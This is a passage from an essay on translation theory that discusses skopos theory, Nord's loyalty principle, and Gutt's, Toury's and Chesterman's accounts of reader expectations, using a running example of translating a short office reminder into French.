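| Expressive | A novel by James Joyce | The artistic form and the author's style, along with accurate content | By writing from the author's standpoint |
| Operative | An advertisement | The effect on the reader's behaviour | By adapting, with new words and images if necessary |

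She added a fourth type for films and other texts that work together with pictures and music. The advice about the same feature differs by type. For instance, a translator should try to keep a metaphor in a novel but need only convey its meaning in an informative text.

Few texts belong to only one type. Munday's example is a company's annual report, which is meant both to inform the directors and to persuade shareholders that the company is well run. He also doubts whether "plain prose" is always right for informative texts. English financial journalism often describes profits as soaring or diving. A translator into a language with more sober financial writing might reasonably write that soaring profits "rose considerably", but a uniformly sober translation into English wouldn't read like English financial journalism.

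Sam's reminder is mostly operative, since its purpose is to get a form from Alex. But the deadline is information, and the phrasing of "No form, no badge" is worth keeping. "Hi Alex" makes contact, a function that Nord took from Jakobson and added to Reiss's three. Reiss tells the translator to judge the result by the predominant function, which here is the effect on Alex. The wording may therefore change as much as that effect requires. A translator might even drop the joke if a French contractor would take it as an insult, though the typology doesn't show whether one would.

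The text types apply only where the function stays constant, and a text can change type in translation. Jonathan Swift wrote *Gulliver's Travels* as an attack on the British government, which makes it mainly operative, but translators now usually treat it as entertaining fiction. An election speech becomes largely informative when it is translated for foreign analysts who want to know what the candidate promised. Vermeer went further and argued that the skopos of the target text determines its type. He mentions Wolfgang Schadewaldt, who turned the *Odyssey* from an epic poem into a German novel and explained why.

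### Fidelity is a purpose too

Vermeer wrote that translators *can* adapt a text to the habits of the new culture but don't have to. He complained that people repeatedly misunderstood him on this point, and many readers have taken skopos theory as a licence for free translation or an instruction to make everything sound local. He names "maximally faithful imitation of the original" as a legitimate skopos, common in literary translation. An exact imitation of the source text's syntax is also legitimate, perhaps to show readers what that syntax is like.

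Nord (2018), in *Skopos Theory and Functionalism in the New Millennium*, calls adaptation "only half the truth" about skopos theory. She describes an experiment by the Brazilian translator Mauricio Mendonça Cardozo, who translated Theodor Storm's novella *Der Schimmelreiter* into Portuguese twice. One version keeps the North German setting and lets it seem foreign. The other, *O centauro bronco* ("The wild centaur"), moves the story to the dry backlands of Brazil. Cardozo called both versions translations.

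Vermeer's best example is a French will from an old textbook. Somebody folded it while the ink was wet, which left blots, and one phrase now reads either as *deux* ("two") or as *d'eux* ("of them"). Each of two nephews inherits 200,000 francs if the mark is a blot, or 100,000 if it is an apostrophe. If a German court is hearing the case, the judge must be able to see the ambiguity, so the translator adds a note explaining both readings. If the will is a minor incident in a novel, a note would interrupt the story, so the translator looks for a similar accident that works in German, such as a doubtful comma in a sum of money.

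Vermeer approves of both the court translator who stays as close to the French as possible and the novelist's translator who changes the figures. In the courtroom he wants a close translation with a note, as Nida probably would. But Nida expects a reason only from a translator who departs from the message, while Vermeer also expects one from a translator who stays close.

Vermeer would therefore ask even a translator who copied Sam's figures unchanged to defend the choice, though "the reader wants to know what the original says" is an easy reason to give.

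### When nobody states the purpose

According to Schäffner, translation "cannot, properly speaking, be carried out at all" unless the target text has a specified skopos, or purpose. Presumably the client doesn't have to state that purpose, since most people who write "translate this" don't, and their requests can still be carried out.

Vermeer asks for less, saying that every commission should state its skopos "explicitly or implicitly", and Schäffner uses the same words in the sentence just before her strict one. His example of an ordinary commission is "Please translate the accompanying text". He observes that clients seldom mention the ultimate purpose, but that the situation usually makes it clear enough. Unless told otherwise, a translator will assume that a technical article about an astronomical discovery should become a technical article for astronomers. If a company orders the translation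 of a business letter, the translator will naturally assume that the company will use the letter. Vermeer concludes that without any specification, we can "still often speak of an implicit (or implied) skopos".

Schäffner's sentence is therefore true if "specified" means that someone has decided the purpose. That person may be the translator, since Vermeer lets translators set their own commissions. The sentence would mislead readers who took it to mean that a translator cannot work without a brief.

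In the example of the astronomers, Vermeer assumes functional constancy, so that a technical article stays a technical article for the same sort of reader. This is odd, because the same essay calls functional constancy the exception. Perhaps he means that the function never stays *exactly* the same once the readers and their situation have changed, but that it is sensible to start by assuming it will. In any case, a translator who follows him here has a default for a request that states no purpose, which is to write a text that does in the new language what the source text did in the old one.

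The word "often" matters because the translator in Vermeer's examples knows a good deal, such as who reads articles on astronomy and usually the company's house style. A stranger who receives Sam's message can infer that it is a reminder and that the French should be one too. This rules out the literal version with its notes about "your" and the date, but it doesn't show whether Alex is a friend. Reiss and Vermeer say that nobody can set a skopos without being able to assess the readers, so by their account the translator has only part of a skopos. The implicit skopos determines what kind of text to write but leaves the register and the date open.

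Vermeer didn't think implicit commissions were good enough. He wanted translators and clients to change their attitude so that clients would explain the purpose in detail wherever possible, although he admitted to "a degree of wishful thinking" about how clear commissions would ever be. Nord took a harder line, arguing that uncooperative clients must "take what they get", which is often a text that may fit many functions without meeting all its readers' needs. The Danish researcher Matilde Nisbeth Brøgger, whom Nord quotes, understands why translators of patient information leaflets work this way when they are short of time and money, but she warns that the leaflets may suffer. A French reminder that suits both friends and strangers might be slightly bland, but a vague leaflet about medicines could do harm.

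### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that the theory covers too much. Koller objected in 1995 that skopos theory was making the contours of translation "steadily vaguer and more difficult to survey". He wanted the source text to be the yardstick for every translation, whatever its purpose. Schäffner reports a similar criticism from Andreas Schreitmüller, who thought Reiss and Vermeer forced quite different relations between texts into one frame, linked only by the notion of an offer of information.

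Reiss replied by defending the wide definition, arguing that once a translator asks what a translation is for, paraphrase, explanation and reformulation come in naturally and need no other name. Vermeer was more cautious than his critics suggest. He accepted that if the gap between the source text and the conditions in the target culture is too great, no translation is possible, "at most a rewritten text or the like". But he didn't say how large the gap has to be, and the chronicle without its comet shows how much the rules would let a translator change and still call the result a translation. This supports Koller's case for a firmer boundary.

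A more philosophical difficulty is whether anything could prove the theory wrong. Chesterman (2017), in a retrospective assessment of skopos theory, calls its empirical status problematic and asks whether it describes what translators do or prescribes what they should do. As a description, it is very hard to refute. When critics point to a translator who copies the source text slavishly, Vermeer answers that copying was the skopos. He answers those who worry that a purpose would narrow the possible readings of a novel by saying that preserving all the readings can be the skopos. He quotes with approval a colleague who called it a "hare-and-tortoise" theory, because wherever the critic runs, the skopos is already there.

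Chesterman's review of Vermeer's 1996 book, *A Skopos Theory of Translation*, describes the skopos as the "ultimate cause" of what a translator does. But if every translation has a skopos by definition, having one can't explain why two translators of the same text produce different results. Only particular purposes can do that, and claims about them can be tested. For example, one could give the same letter to two groups of translators with different briefs and see whether the translations differ as the theory predicts.

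Vermeer often presents the theory as advice, and advice doesn't need to be falsifiable. He wants translators to know what a translation is for, to escape the "corset" of enforced literalness, and to take responsibility for whether the text works. This is good advice, but a smaller achievement than a general theory of translation.

The last complaint is that people who look only at the purpose neglect the words. Newmark accused the functionalists of oversimplifying, and of stressing the message at the expense of richness of meaning and the authority of the source text. Chesterman pointed out in 1994 that a translation can fully achieve its skopos and still be poor in vocabulary, grammar or style. Defenders usually reply that such critics lift texts out of their environment to compare them, which Holz-Mänttäri likened to dissecting a dead specimen. This reply answers a critic who marks the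 British-style obituary down for leaving out the German phrases, but it doesn't answer Chesterman, because a clumsy sentence in a manual is still clumsy even if readers can use the manual to run the machine.

Reiss and Vermeer did pay attention to single words. In *The Jungle Book*, Father Wolf speaks of "fat Waingunga bullocks", and the German translator Dagobert von Mikusch wrote *Ochsen*, "oxen", which is a correct dictionary translation. But Germans think of an ox as stupid and perhaps dangerous, whereas Reiss and Vermeer say that an Indian bullock stands for gentle strength and that killing one is cowardly. They suggest *Büffel*, "buffalo". The suggestion is good, but they reach it by comparing what the word implied in Kipling's India with what it implies to Germans, without reference to a skopos.

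Vermeer conceded, as Nord did later, that even a very specific skopos leaves some choices open. He thought translators could rely on little more than intuition to make them.

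## Function plus loyalty: Nord's limit on purpose

If the purpose governs everything, a client with a dishonest purpose can order a dishonest translation. Anthony Pym complained in 1996 that functionalism produced "mercenary experts" who would serve any purpose for pay. Christiane Nord, herself a skopos theorist, thought the complaint deserved an answer. Reiss and Vermeer had written that the end justifies the means, and Nord (2007) admits in *Function plus Loyalty* that this principle would let clients and translators manipulate a source text as they pleased.

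Nord could accept that in a general theory, since nobody has to apply a general theory directly. But translators work for particular people in particular cultures, and she holds that they have obligations to those people.

### Loyalty and fidelity

Nord uses the word "loyalty" for the translator's responsibility to the author of the source text, the client and the readers of the target text. She added it to skopos theory in 1989 as an ethical limit on the purposes a translator may accept. Translators owe this loyalty partly because these people usually can't check the work. According to *The ethical dimension of translation revision*, an empirical study, they often have to trust the translator to respect what the author meant.

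Nord distinguishes fidelity, a relation between texts, from loyalty, a relation between people. Her example of a translation that is faithful but not loyal involves the Greek word *porneia*, which in the New Testament can mean prostitution, adultery, incest or marriage to a heathen, depending on the passage. A translator who writes "fornication" every time is faithful to the Greek wording. But English readers then think Paul is condemning all sex outside marriage and find him old-fashioned. German readers see *Unzucht*, an obsolete legal word for punishable sexual practices, and decide that he is talking about somebody else. Nord thinks this is disloyal to Paul, who wanted his readers to change their ways, and to the readers, who believe they are getting his real appeal.

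In 1999 Nord and her husband, the New Testament scholar Klaus Berger, published their own German translation. They used modern words in some of these passages, including "sex scandal" for a man sleeping with his mother. One reviewer called the modernization "completely idiotic". Nord replied that they had explained their method in the preface, and that once translators have stated their purpose, critics can judge only whether they achieved it. That last claim is too strong, because a critic may still think the purpose was a poor one, even if a preface warns readers that they aren't holding a conventional Bible.

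The preface matters to Nord because loyalty includes a duty to be open. In *Scopos, Loyalty, and Translational Conventions*, Nord says that translators must not deceive readers by departing from their expectations of a translation without explaining what they are doing and why. She also says that translators must not reverse the author's intentions.

### Documentary and instrumental translation

Nord divides translations into two types. Documentary translation shows its readers what somebody said to somebody else in another culture. Instrumental translation works as a text of its own in the new culture. (House ties the choice between overt and covert translation to the source text, whereas Nord ties hers to the brief.) In the textbook chapter *Functionalism in translator training*, Nord distinguishes seven sub-types:

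| Type | Sub-type | What the translator does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | Interlinear | Reproduces the structure of the foreign language word for word | Examples in comparative linguistics |
| Documentary | Literal | Keeps the words but follows the grammar of the new language | A foreign politician's remarks in a newspaper |
| Documentary | Philological | Translates fairly literally and explains the culture in notes or a glossary | Homer |
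| Documentary | Exoticizing | Leaves a story in its foreign setting | A novel by Gabriel García Márquez |
| Instrumental | Equifunctional | Aims at the same functions as the source text | "No entry" for *Zutritt verboten!* |
| Instrumental | Heterofunctional | Changes the functions or their order of importance | *Don Quixote* as a children's book |
| Instrumental | Homologous | Aims at a similar standing in the new literature | Ben Jonson's English version of a dinner invitation by Catullus |

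Colombian readers can compare García Márquez's village of Macondo with places they know, while European readers learn about an exotic country. The function changes although the translator leaves the village unchanged, which Nord considers inevitable. Nord classes even Nida's dynamic equivalence as heterofunctional, because the translator changes what the text refers to in order to preserve its appeal to the reader, as Phillips did with the holy kiss.

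A translator can also change the type by accident. A German tourist brochure about Munich's specialities opens with the proverb *Liebe geht durch den Magen*, "Love passes through the stomach". Germans already know the saying, so it serves only as a friendly opening. The French translator translated it literally and added that it was a German proverb, so French readers learn something about Germans instead of being welcomed.

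Nord divides translations into two kinds, as many earlier writers did, but unlike them she prefers neither. *Translating as a Purposeful Activity* (Nord, 2005) gives the example of a Brazilian school report that an applicant sends to a German university. The translation must remain a Brazilian report, with an annex explaining the marks, and not become a German school-leaving certificate.

### Two translations of Olivier

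The two translations of Olivier's critique of Freud show the difference within a single sentence. Nord suggests reading each translator's foreword as a "self-imposed brief". George Craig wanted his English to follow Olivier's changes of tempo and tone, which he thought closer to impatient speech than to systematic exposition. Siegfried Reinke promised German readers that he would translate her metaphors and puns as literally as possible, with notes where necessary. Nord classes Craig's aim as instrumental and Reinke's as documentary.

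Olivier writes that the father, *dans nos pays latins* ("in our Latin countries"), is not meant to look after the baby. Craig writes "In 'Latin' countries like France". Olivier's "our" includes her French readers but not English ones, so Craig names the country. Nord approves because naming France shows that Olivier is criticising her own society.

Reinke keeps the "our" in *in unseren romanischen Ländern* ("in our Romance-speaking countries"), which leaves German readers wondering who "we" are. He adds a footnote saying the same is probably true of other countries. Nord calls the note redundant and rather patronising, because readers elsewhere can make the comparison themselves. A note reminding them that Olivier writes as a Frenchwoman would have been more useful.

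Craig made another change, which Nord doesn't discuss. In the French, Olivier's father is not *destiné* to look after the baby, which suggests something like destiny, and Reinke's *bestimmt* keeps this. In Craig's version the father "has not been brought up to" do it, so the cause is now his upbringing. This reads well and may even be what Olivier thinks, but it is a claim about why fathers behave as they do, and an English reader can't tell that the translator added it.

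### The order of decisions

Nord recommends that translators work from the top down, so that each decision narrows the ones below it:

1. The brief, from which the translator chooses documentary or instrumental translation and a sub-type.
2. Pragmatics, here the references that depend on who is speaking, to whom, when and where, such as "our countries". A documentary translator generally keeps those of the source text, and an instrumental translator adjusts them to the new readers.
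3. Cultural conventions, such as how people write titles and names.
4. Language. Most clients expect normal grammar and idiom, but an interlinear translation or a remark about a phrase may need something closer to the original.
5. Context, which usually settles which of several possible words fits.
6. The translator's personal preference, for whatever doubts remain.

Choosing a documentary translation doesn't settle every smaller decision. Olivier refers to the historian Pierre Chaunu as "M. P. Chaunu", which Reinke translates as *ein Monsieur P. Chaunu*, and this sounds sneering in German. Nord says that even a documentary translator would normally refer to Chaunu the way Germans refer to historians, unless the translation is meant to show the French convention.

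The most convincing case for starting at the top is Reinke's translation of a passage by Olivier. Olivier mentions a game with a cotton reel as one of the best known, and says that the child uses it to represent the mother's absence. Hardly anyone has heard of this game, which is probably why Reinke replaced it with Diabolo, a juggling toy that doesn't fit Olivier's explanation. Olivier meant that it was one of the best known of Freud's examples. Freud had watched his grandson throw a wooden reel over the side of his cot and pull it back by the string. A translator who begins by asking who Olivier is arguing with will look for the game in Freud, though Nord concedes that in the 1980s this would have meant a lot of searching through his collected works.

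Nord also concedes that the procedure may seem too slow for people with tight deadlines. She answers that students who practise it from the beginning will come to do it without thinking. Translators can return to earlier steps to do research and make corrections.

### When the client wants "just a translation"

This whole order depends on the brief, but clients who ask for "just a translation" hardly give one. Nord tells the translator to interpret the request, and in *Manipulation and Loyalty in Functional Translation* lists three ways to find out the purpose: relying on experience of similar jobs, looking for clues, and asking the client.

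In *Defining Translation Functions*, Nord explains that experienced translators often don't need to ask for instructions because they know what a particular kind of client usually wants done with a particular kind of text. She likes the English word "brief" because it suggests a barrister, who receives instructions and is then free, as the responsible expert, to carry them out. Students lack this experience, so she wants teachers to give them a brief with every task.

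Nord's worked example shows how much a translator can infer. An estate agent in the Spanish seaside town of Cullera wants to sell apartments to foreign holidaymakers and asks for the folder in German, English and French. She works out that the readers already know and like the place, have money, and will pick up the folder at the office or the building site. So the folder should attract, inform and persuade them, as it does in Spanish.

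This affects single phrases. *Soleamiento adecuado*, "adequate sunshine", is too weak for Germans who came to Spain for the sun, so the translator may write "sunny, south-facing", since the Spanish leaflet also says that the building faces south. "The quietest place" may have to become "a nice and quiet part" for English readers, who have a stricter idea of quiet. Tax reductions don't apply to foreigners unless they live and work in Spain, and the translator has to say so.

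Nearly all of this comes from knowing the town, the agent and the customers. A translator who received the same folder by email from a stranger could infer that it was meant to sell apartments, but not that the readers were already in Cullera.

### What the translator owes Sam and Alex

Sam's reminder is an easy case at the top of Nord's order because its function is clear from the text. Nord would presumably want an instrumental, equifunctional translation for Alex. The French-speaking judge would get a documentary one. Nord says loyalty is usually not a problem when the function is this clear.

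The difficulties come lower down. The date is a pragmatic problem, because the meaning of 07/08 depends on where Sam is writing. The choice between *ton* and *votre* is a problem of convention, and Nord says that the form of address is one of the most important ways of making contact with a reader. Making contact can easily go wrong. A hotel list for Bremen greeted German visitors with a proverb promising that a well-made bed means a good night's sleep. The English version told them that "As you make your bed so you must lie on it", which sounds more like a warning than a welcome.

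Neither difficulty ranks at the bottom of the order, where the translator may follow personal taste, so a translator working from the top down has to go back to the brief and find out more.

Loyalty is another reason not to copy the figures. Nord observes that translators can deceive people without anyone noticing, sometimes just by "faithfully" translating the source text.

Nord generally wants translators to resolve ambiguities for readers who can't do it themselves, provided that they disclose the decision, for instance in a footnote. John 1:5 can mean either that the darkness did not understand the light or that it did not overcome it. She and Berger chose the second reading, arguing that biblical authors tend to write concretely and that nobody who wanted followers would begin by calling the cause hopeless. There is no comparable argument for reading 07/08 as 7 August rather than 8 July.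 If Sam can't be reached, the translator can still send the French back with a line saying "I have read 07/08 as 7 August and assumed that you and Alex say *vous*." Nord doesn't discuss such notes, but they follow from the duty of openness she gives translators, and Sam could correct the French before Alex saw it.

### When the author and the client want different things

Sam is both author and client, which makes loyalty simpler than it often is. The Nicaraguan priest Ernesto Cardenal dedicated his enthusiastic book about Cuba after the revolution to the Cuban people and to Fidel. The 1972 German translation omits the dedication and, by Nord's account, reads like a moderate and fairly objective travel report. She thinks the West German publisher may not have dared to present a pro-Communist author. This version may have suited the publisher, but it deceived Cardenal and his readers. She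 says the translator should have argued with the publisher and, if necessary, turned down the job.

Nord's other case comes from a book on the philosophy of education by the Spanish author Octavi Fullat, which she co-translated into German. Fullat wrote that the positivism of certain philosophers made him vomit. Nord and her co-translator wrote *ist schwer zu ertragen*, "is hard to bear". They believed that Fullat would probably have insisted on the literal translation if they had asked him. But German academics wouldn't have taken the book seriously with that wording. The translators held themselves responsible for his reputation in Germany, and reasoned that they were the experts on translation, as he was on education.

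So a loyal translator may tone down Fullat but not Cardenal. The distinction is defensible because Fullat's readers still learn that he can't stand positivism, while Cardenal's readers come away with the wrong idea of his politics. But Nord doesn't mention telling Fullat or his readers about the change, though elsewhere she makes openness part of loyalty. Leaving an author out of a decision because he would probably say no is a poor way to earn his trust. Loyalty to Fullat could as reasonably have led another translator to keep the reference to vomit, perhaps while warning him how Germans would react.

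Loyalty therefore rules out some translations but doesn't determine which of the rest to choose. Nord more or less accepts this. She says that respecting people doesn't mean doing what they expect, because conflicting expectations would leave the translator in an "insoluble dilemma". Her solution is for translators to explain their decisions. This works well when the translator can reach someone involved, but much less well when the finished text goes straight to a reader with no room for a preface.

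Other critics have questioned the translator's place in Nord's approach. *The ethical dimension of translation revision* reports Pym's objection that Nord makes the translator a subordinate who applies criteria set by others. The translators in the Fullat case hardly fit that description. According to the same study, Michael Schreiber objected that her approach leaves out the translator's own legitimate interests. The abstract of Schreiber's *Loyalität und Literatur* (2006) mentions a proposal by Erich Prunč and Ulrich Kautz to add loyalty to oneself. Nord does include translators' responsibility "towards themselves" in her 2007 article, though she makes little use of it there.

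### Whether convention brings equivalence back

Nord describes loyalty as an "empty slot" that each culture fills with its own idea of translation. Some readers expect the author's exact opinion, others want the formal features of the original, and others are happy with a free but readable text. Where people expect a close translation, a loyal translator has to provide one or tell them that the translation isn't close.

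Nord quotes Vermeer's description of imitating the source text as the idea of translation "conventional in our culture area today". If Vermeer was right, Nord's loyalty principle makes something very like equivalence the default again. A translator who has no stated purpose and cannot add an explanation has to stay close to the source text, because readers who hold this idea will assume the translation does so.

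Nord's position still differs from Koller's. He makes equivalence part of the definition of a translation, so a text without it isn't a translation, even if a preface explains the departure. For Nord, the requirement depends on what readers expect, and translators can depart from it if they are open about doing so. It presumably also varies with the kind of text, since readers of a washing machine manual don't expect it to reproduce the rhythm of the original.

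Nord's own example shows a problem with relying on convention. Readers have become so used to "fornication" that they regard other translations of *porneia* as wrong, but "fornication" misrepresents Paul. The translator can't both meet the readers' expectations and represent Paul accurately. Nord sides with Paul and explains her choice in the preface.

Nord also has little evidence of what readers expect. When she says that most of them would want a philological translation of Paul, she introduces the claim with "I suppose". In *Defining Translation Functions*, she concedes to Koller that the principles of skopos theory rest on observations of practice, without a thorough analysis of large collections of translations. A translator who wants to be loyal to readers without consulting them needs to know what they expect of a text called a translation.

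## What readers expect of a text presented as a translation

Nord wanted translators to respect readers' expectations but mostly had to assume what they were. Ernst-August Gutt, a German linguist and translation consultant, derives them from how people understand one another in general. Gideon Toury looks at what translators in a given culture do, and Andrew Chesterman looks at what its readers will accept. Their views are most useful when there is no brief, because people bring expectations to a translation even when nobody has stated its purpose.

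### Translation as a report

Gutt's *A theoretical account of translation* builds on relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's account of communication. In this theory, words are only evidence of what a speaker means, and listeners infer the meaning by combining them with what they already know (the context). Anyone who asks for their attention implies that the message will be worth the effort, so listeners can settle on the first interpretation that fits. For example, "There is a police car over there" may mean "Let's ask for help" to people whose car has broken down, and "Turn off here" to someone driving with one headlight.

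It is hard to give new readers the meaning the original readers got, because the two groups know different things. In Mark's gospel, four men lower a paralysed friend through a roof. A helper on one Bible translation, who was used to steep thatched roofs, assumed that a miracle had got the men up there. Some Bible translators would add that the men climbed the stairs. Gutt thinks this treats a gap in the readers' knowledge as a fault in the wording, and says that such additions have only partly worked.

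Ernst-August Gutt classes translation as "interpretive use", which means saying something because it resembles what someone else said or thought. A reviewer who summarises a book's argument does this without endorsing it. Listeners can mistake such a report for the speaker's own opinion. For example, Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, outlined Nazi thinking in a speech without always marking it as quotation, and the uproar contributed to his resignation. On this view a translator is also reporting, and readers may expect a translation to resemble the original.

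Resemblance comes in degrees. *The Relevance of Translation Studies*, a review of Gutt's work, quotes Wilson and Sperber's definition, by which two statements resemble each other to the extent that they share implications in a given context. Gutt imagines a stranger who stops him in the street and describes his money troubles. Gutt could repeat the conversation to a friend word for word or say, "Oh, he wanted some money." Even the short answer resembles what the stranger said, though the stranger never asked for money outright.

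### Direct and indirect translation

Indirect translation works like indirect quotation. The translation resembles the original closely enough in the respects that matter to its readers, who can interpret it using what they already know. It can be anything from a summary to an expanded version.

Direct translation works like direct quotation. Gutt calls a text a direct translation if and only if it "purports to interpretively resemble the original completely". "Completely" covers everything the author meant to convey, stated or implied. "Purports" allows for failure, since differences between the two languages may make complete resemblance impossible. The claim holds only for readers who interpret the text in the context the author had in mind. Readers therefore have to find out about Palestinian roofs for themselves, and the translator must leave out any mention of the stairs.

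Preserving a sentence's emphasis is different from translating it word for word. English speakers can highlight a word by stressing it, but Amharic has no such stress, so a translator into Amharic rearranges the sentence instead. A Russian version of *A Tale of Two Cities* went wrong by ignoring sentence structure. It merged the two statements in "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times" into one. Gutt argues that the separate statements sound like the opinions of different people, whom Dickens is mocking, and that the merged version loses this irony because it reads like a paradox of his own.

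In *Direct Translation*, Smith (2020) says this approach puts "maximum resemblance over instant impact". Smith measures accuracy by whether readers of the translation can infer what a *modern* reader of the original could. Like Arnold's test for Homer, this measure relies on living readers.

Pym's *Exploring Translation Theories* (2014) discusses an example of Gutt's in which Mary says, "The back door is open", meaning that someone should close it before thieves get in. Someone reporting this can repeat her words or say, "We should close the back door." Either works if the listener knows about the thieves, but otherwise only the second is likely to. Pym says Gutt prefers repeating her words and wants the audience to make up for what it doesn't know. Gutt's article is more permissive than that. It treats indirect translation as the general case and allows a translator to aim for complete resemblance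 in one passage and less in the next.

### Why Gutt does without a theory of purposes

In John Braine's novel *Room at the Top*, the sky is "the grey of Guiseley sandstone". The German scholar Wolfram Wilss thought that a translator could write "sandstone" for readers with purely literary interests, but had to keep "Guiseley" for those who also wanted to learn about the region. He concluded that equivalence can't be part of a general theory of translation. Gutt replied that a theory that needs a new version for every text explains nothing. He argues that one principle covers both cases, namely that the translator keeps whatever is relevant enough to the readers to be worth their effort. He regards Newmark's rules about metaphors and key terms as applications of the same principle.

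He also thinks it pointless to sort indirect translations into types, because resemblance runs continuously from none to complete, and complete resemblance is the only non-arbitrary point on that scale.

Gutt leaves one large group of texts out of this scheme. Suppose a company exports photocopiers to East Africa and has its English manual put into Swahili. The customers want to run the machine and don't care whether an English manual exists. The company could equally have asked a Swahili-speaking technician to write the Swahili manual from scratch. Gutt calls this "incidental" translation and wonders whether it counts as translation at all, while skopos theorists would consider it an ordinary translation job.

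So Gutt can do without purposes partly because he sets aside the texts in which purpose matters most. To translate the remaining texts, translators still have to know who the readers are and what they want, which is much of what a brief would tell them. The principle of relevance is also about as hard to refute as the skopos rule, since one can always say that a successful translation was relevant enough. Gutt does add an explanation of why readers expect a translation to resemble its source. Reiss and Vermeer rank the relation to the source text last among their rules, while Gutt makes it the reason for offering readers the translation.

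*On the Nature and Treatment of Implicit Information in Literary Translation*, an article that applies relevance theory to novels and poems, adds that the kind of resemblance to the original that an audience expects is part of the context. Finding out what readers in a particular country expect requires empirical research.

### What a culture accepts as translation

Toury asked which relations between two texts people in a particular culture accept as translation. He starts from the assumed translation, which is any text that people in the target culture present or regard as a translation, for whatever reason. A novel that its author falsely presents as a translation therefore counts as one until somebody finds out. According to Pym, Toury thinks that people who regard a text as a translation assume that there is an earlier text in another language, that the translation took over some of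 its features, and that the two texts are related in definite ways.

In *The Nature and Role of Norms in Translation* (1995), an essay that Venuti reprints, Toury uses norms to explain the regularities in translators' work. A norm is a shared idea of what is right, turned into instructions for particular situations. Norms are less binding than absolute rules but more binding than personal quirks. A translator who breaks one usually faces consequences, which range from having a reviser change the text to losing recognition as a translator.

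Toury calls the translator's most general choice the initial norm. Translators can follow the norms of the source text, which produces an adequate translation in his sense (the reverse of Reiss and Vermeer's), or those of the target culture, which produces an acceptable one. The choice is "initial" because it logically outranks the others, though translators don't necessarily make it first. Every actual translation is some compromise between the two.

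Pym's example is nineteenth-century French translators, who turned foreign verse into prose. No regulation required this, but publishers ordered prose and readers expected it. German translators of the early nineteenth century, by contrast, reproduced Homer's hexameters in German. Toury says that norms determine the type and degree of equivalence that translations show. For him, the French prose and the German hexameters would both be equivalent to their originals, each in the way its readers accepted. He thus uses "equivalence" for something a historian discovers about translations, whereas Nida and Koller had used it to tell translators what to aim for.

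### Expectancy norms

In *From 'Is' to 'Ought'*, Chesterman distinguishes professional norms, which govern how translators work, from expectancy norms, which rest on what prospective readers expect the finished translation to be like. Professional norms cover matters such as the translator's accountability and the relation between the source text and the translation. Pym gives the example of a country where translators usually add explanatory footnotes. That practice may be a professional norm, but if readers are annoyed when the footnotes are missing, the translator has broken an expectancy norm.

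Pym proposes that whenever people take a text to be a translation, they assume its length roughly reflects the length of the original. They also assume that "I" refers to the same person in both texts, although someone else chose the words of the translation.

Both apply to Sam's reminder. If Alex knew that the long *Bonjour* letter was a translation, Alex would probably think Sam was wordier than the original shows. If a translator added "I have read 07/08 as 7 August" to the French message, Alex would think Sam had written it, so such a note has to be clearly separate from the translation.

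### Sam's message without a brief

In Gutt's theory, a missing brief doesn't remove the reader's presumption of resemblance. But "translate this" doesn't show who the reader is, because either the sender or the recipient of a message could type it. If Alex reads no English and pastes Sam's message into an AI translator, Alex will take the French as a report of what Sam wrote. If Sam pastes it in and sends Alex the result, Alex may never learn that there was an English text. For Alex the French is then like the Swahili manual, and only Sam expects it to resemble an original.

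The forced choice between *ton* and *votre* can also mislead readers in a way Gutt describes. Readers who presume complete resemblance draw conclusions from all sorts of stylistic details. Where the languages differ, some of these conclusions will be wrong, and readers who don't know the source language can't tell. So Alex may read *votre* in the translation and decide that Sam is being distant.

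The date is harder still. A child can repeat a sentence without understanding it, but Gutt says a translator must work out the whole meaning before producing a text that completely resembles the original. A translator who copies 07/08 without knowing which day Sam meant is only repeating, like the child. The copied figures are enough if Alex knows that Sam is American and so puts the month first, because Alex then has the context Sam assumed.

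Carl's *Representation and Resemblance in Translation* reports that Gutt later distinguished a "stimulus mode" of translating, which is tied closely to linguistic forms, from an "interpretive mode". The French-speaking judge needs the stimulus mode, and therefore needs the copied figures.

Toury would ask how people usually translate office mail into French. He points out that even when a language forces a translator to depart from the source text, there is generally more than one way to do so, and norms guide the choice. If translators normally write *votre* when they don't know how well two people know each other, that is a reason to write *votre* here. That choice is reasonable, but if it is wrong, two friends will sound like strangers. Norms don't help determine which day Sam meant, because they only cover how French people write dates.

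Gutt remarked that machine translation would need programs that can work out interpretations and compare them. The language model given a description of the sarcastic chat did something like this, but Sam's message has no such description.

### Whether expectations can justify a default

A default based on readers' expectations depends on which readers are meant. Toury thinks it unlikely that a norm will hold across cultures, or even throughout one society. Several sets of norms often compete, and he notes that beginners often follow outdated ones, especially if their teachers do. It is also hard to tell when a habit has become a norm. *How are translation norms negotiated?*, a study of Chinese institutional translation, quotes Toury's later admission that it is "a moot question" how small a pattern still counts as a regularity.

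The idea of a translation also varies between cultures. Pym cites the Sanskrit and Hindi word *anuvad*, which he understands to mean roughly "saying later" and which suggests updating a text more than carrying it across. He says that many cultures don't separate translation from what Westerners would call adaptation or rewriting, though the Western notion has now spread around the world. A default of close resemblance therefore suits some users of an AI translator better than others, since in some places a freer version wouldn't surprise readers.

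The fact that translators regularly do something doesn't show that they ought to do it. Pym traces the French habit of turning verse into prose to a belief that French culture was superior and had no need of foreign forms. Anyone who rejects that belief has little reason to follow the habit. Toury claims only to explain what translators do, and he warns that people who state norms often want to impose them, so their statements may not match practice. Gutt likewise says that his account doesn't tell translators what to do.

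Chesterman tries to get from "is" to "ought" by looking for laws in the strategies of competent professionals, whom he treats as the people who establish the norms. This is more promising than averaging everybody's habits, but deciding who is competent already requires a view of what good translation is. Pym reports a more modest claim of Chesterman's, that research on norms can predict whether a translation will succeed when it breaks a dominant norm. This claim is easier to defend, and a translator who wants readers to accept the text can use such a prediction without believing that the norm is right.

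Readers may also be wrong about how translators work. Pym borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's observation that laws don't adapt to the number of criminals. Similarly, readers may keep insisting that translations shouldn't adapt foreign texts to local habits, however often translators do it. Pym thinks equivalence exists mainly as a belief of this kind, and he reads Gutt and Toury as thinking so too. He calls it a convenient fiction that saves people the work of checking a text they couldn't read.

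Readers' beliefs about a translation matter even when they are false, because readers act on them. A reader who can't check a translation will blame or credit the author for whatever is in it. Nobuyuki Yuasa translated the first line of a haiku by Basho, literally "An old pond", as "Breaking the silence of an ancient pond". *On the Nature and Treatment of Implicit Information in Literary Translation* points out that English readers will probably assume that Basho himself wanted to draw their attention to the silence, which he had only hinted at. Yuasa had good reasons for the addition and explained them in print, but someone who reads only the English line can't know that.

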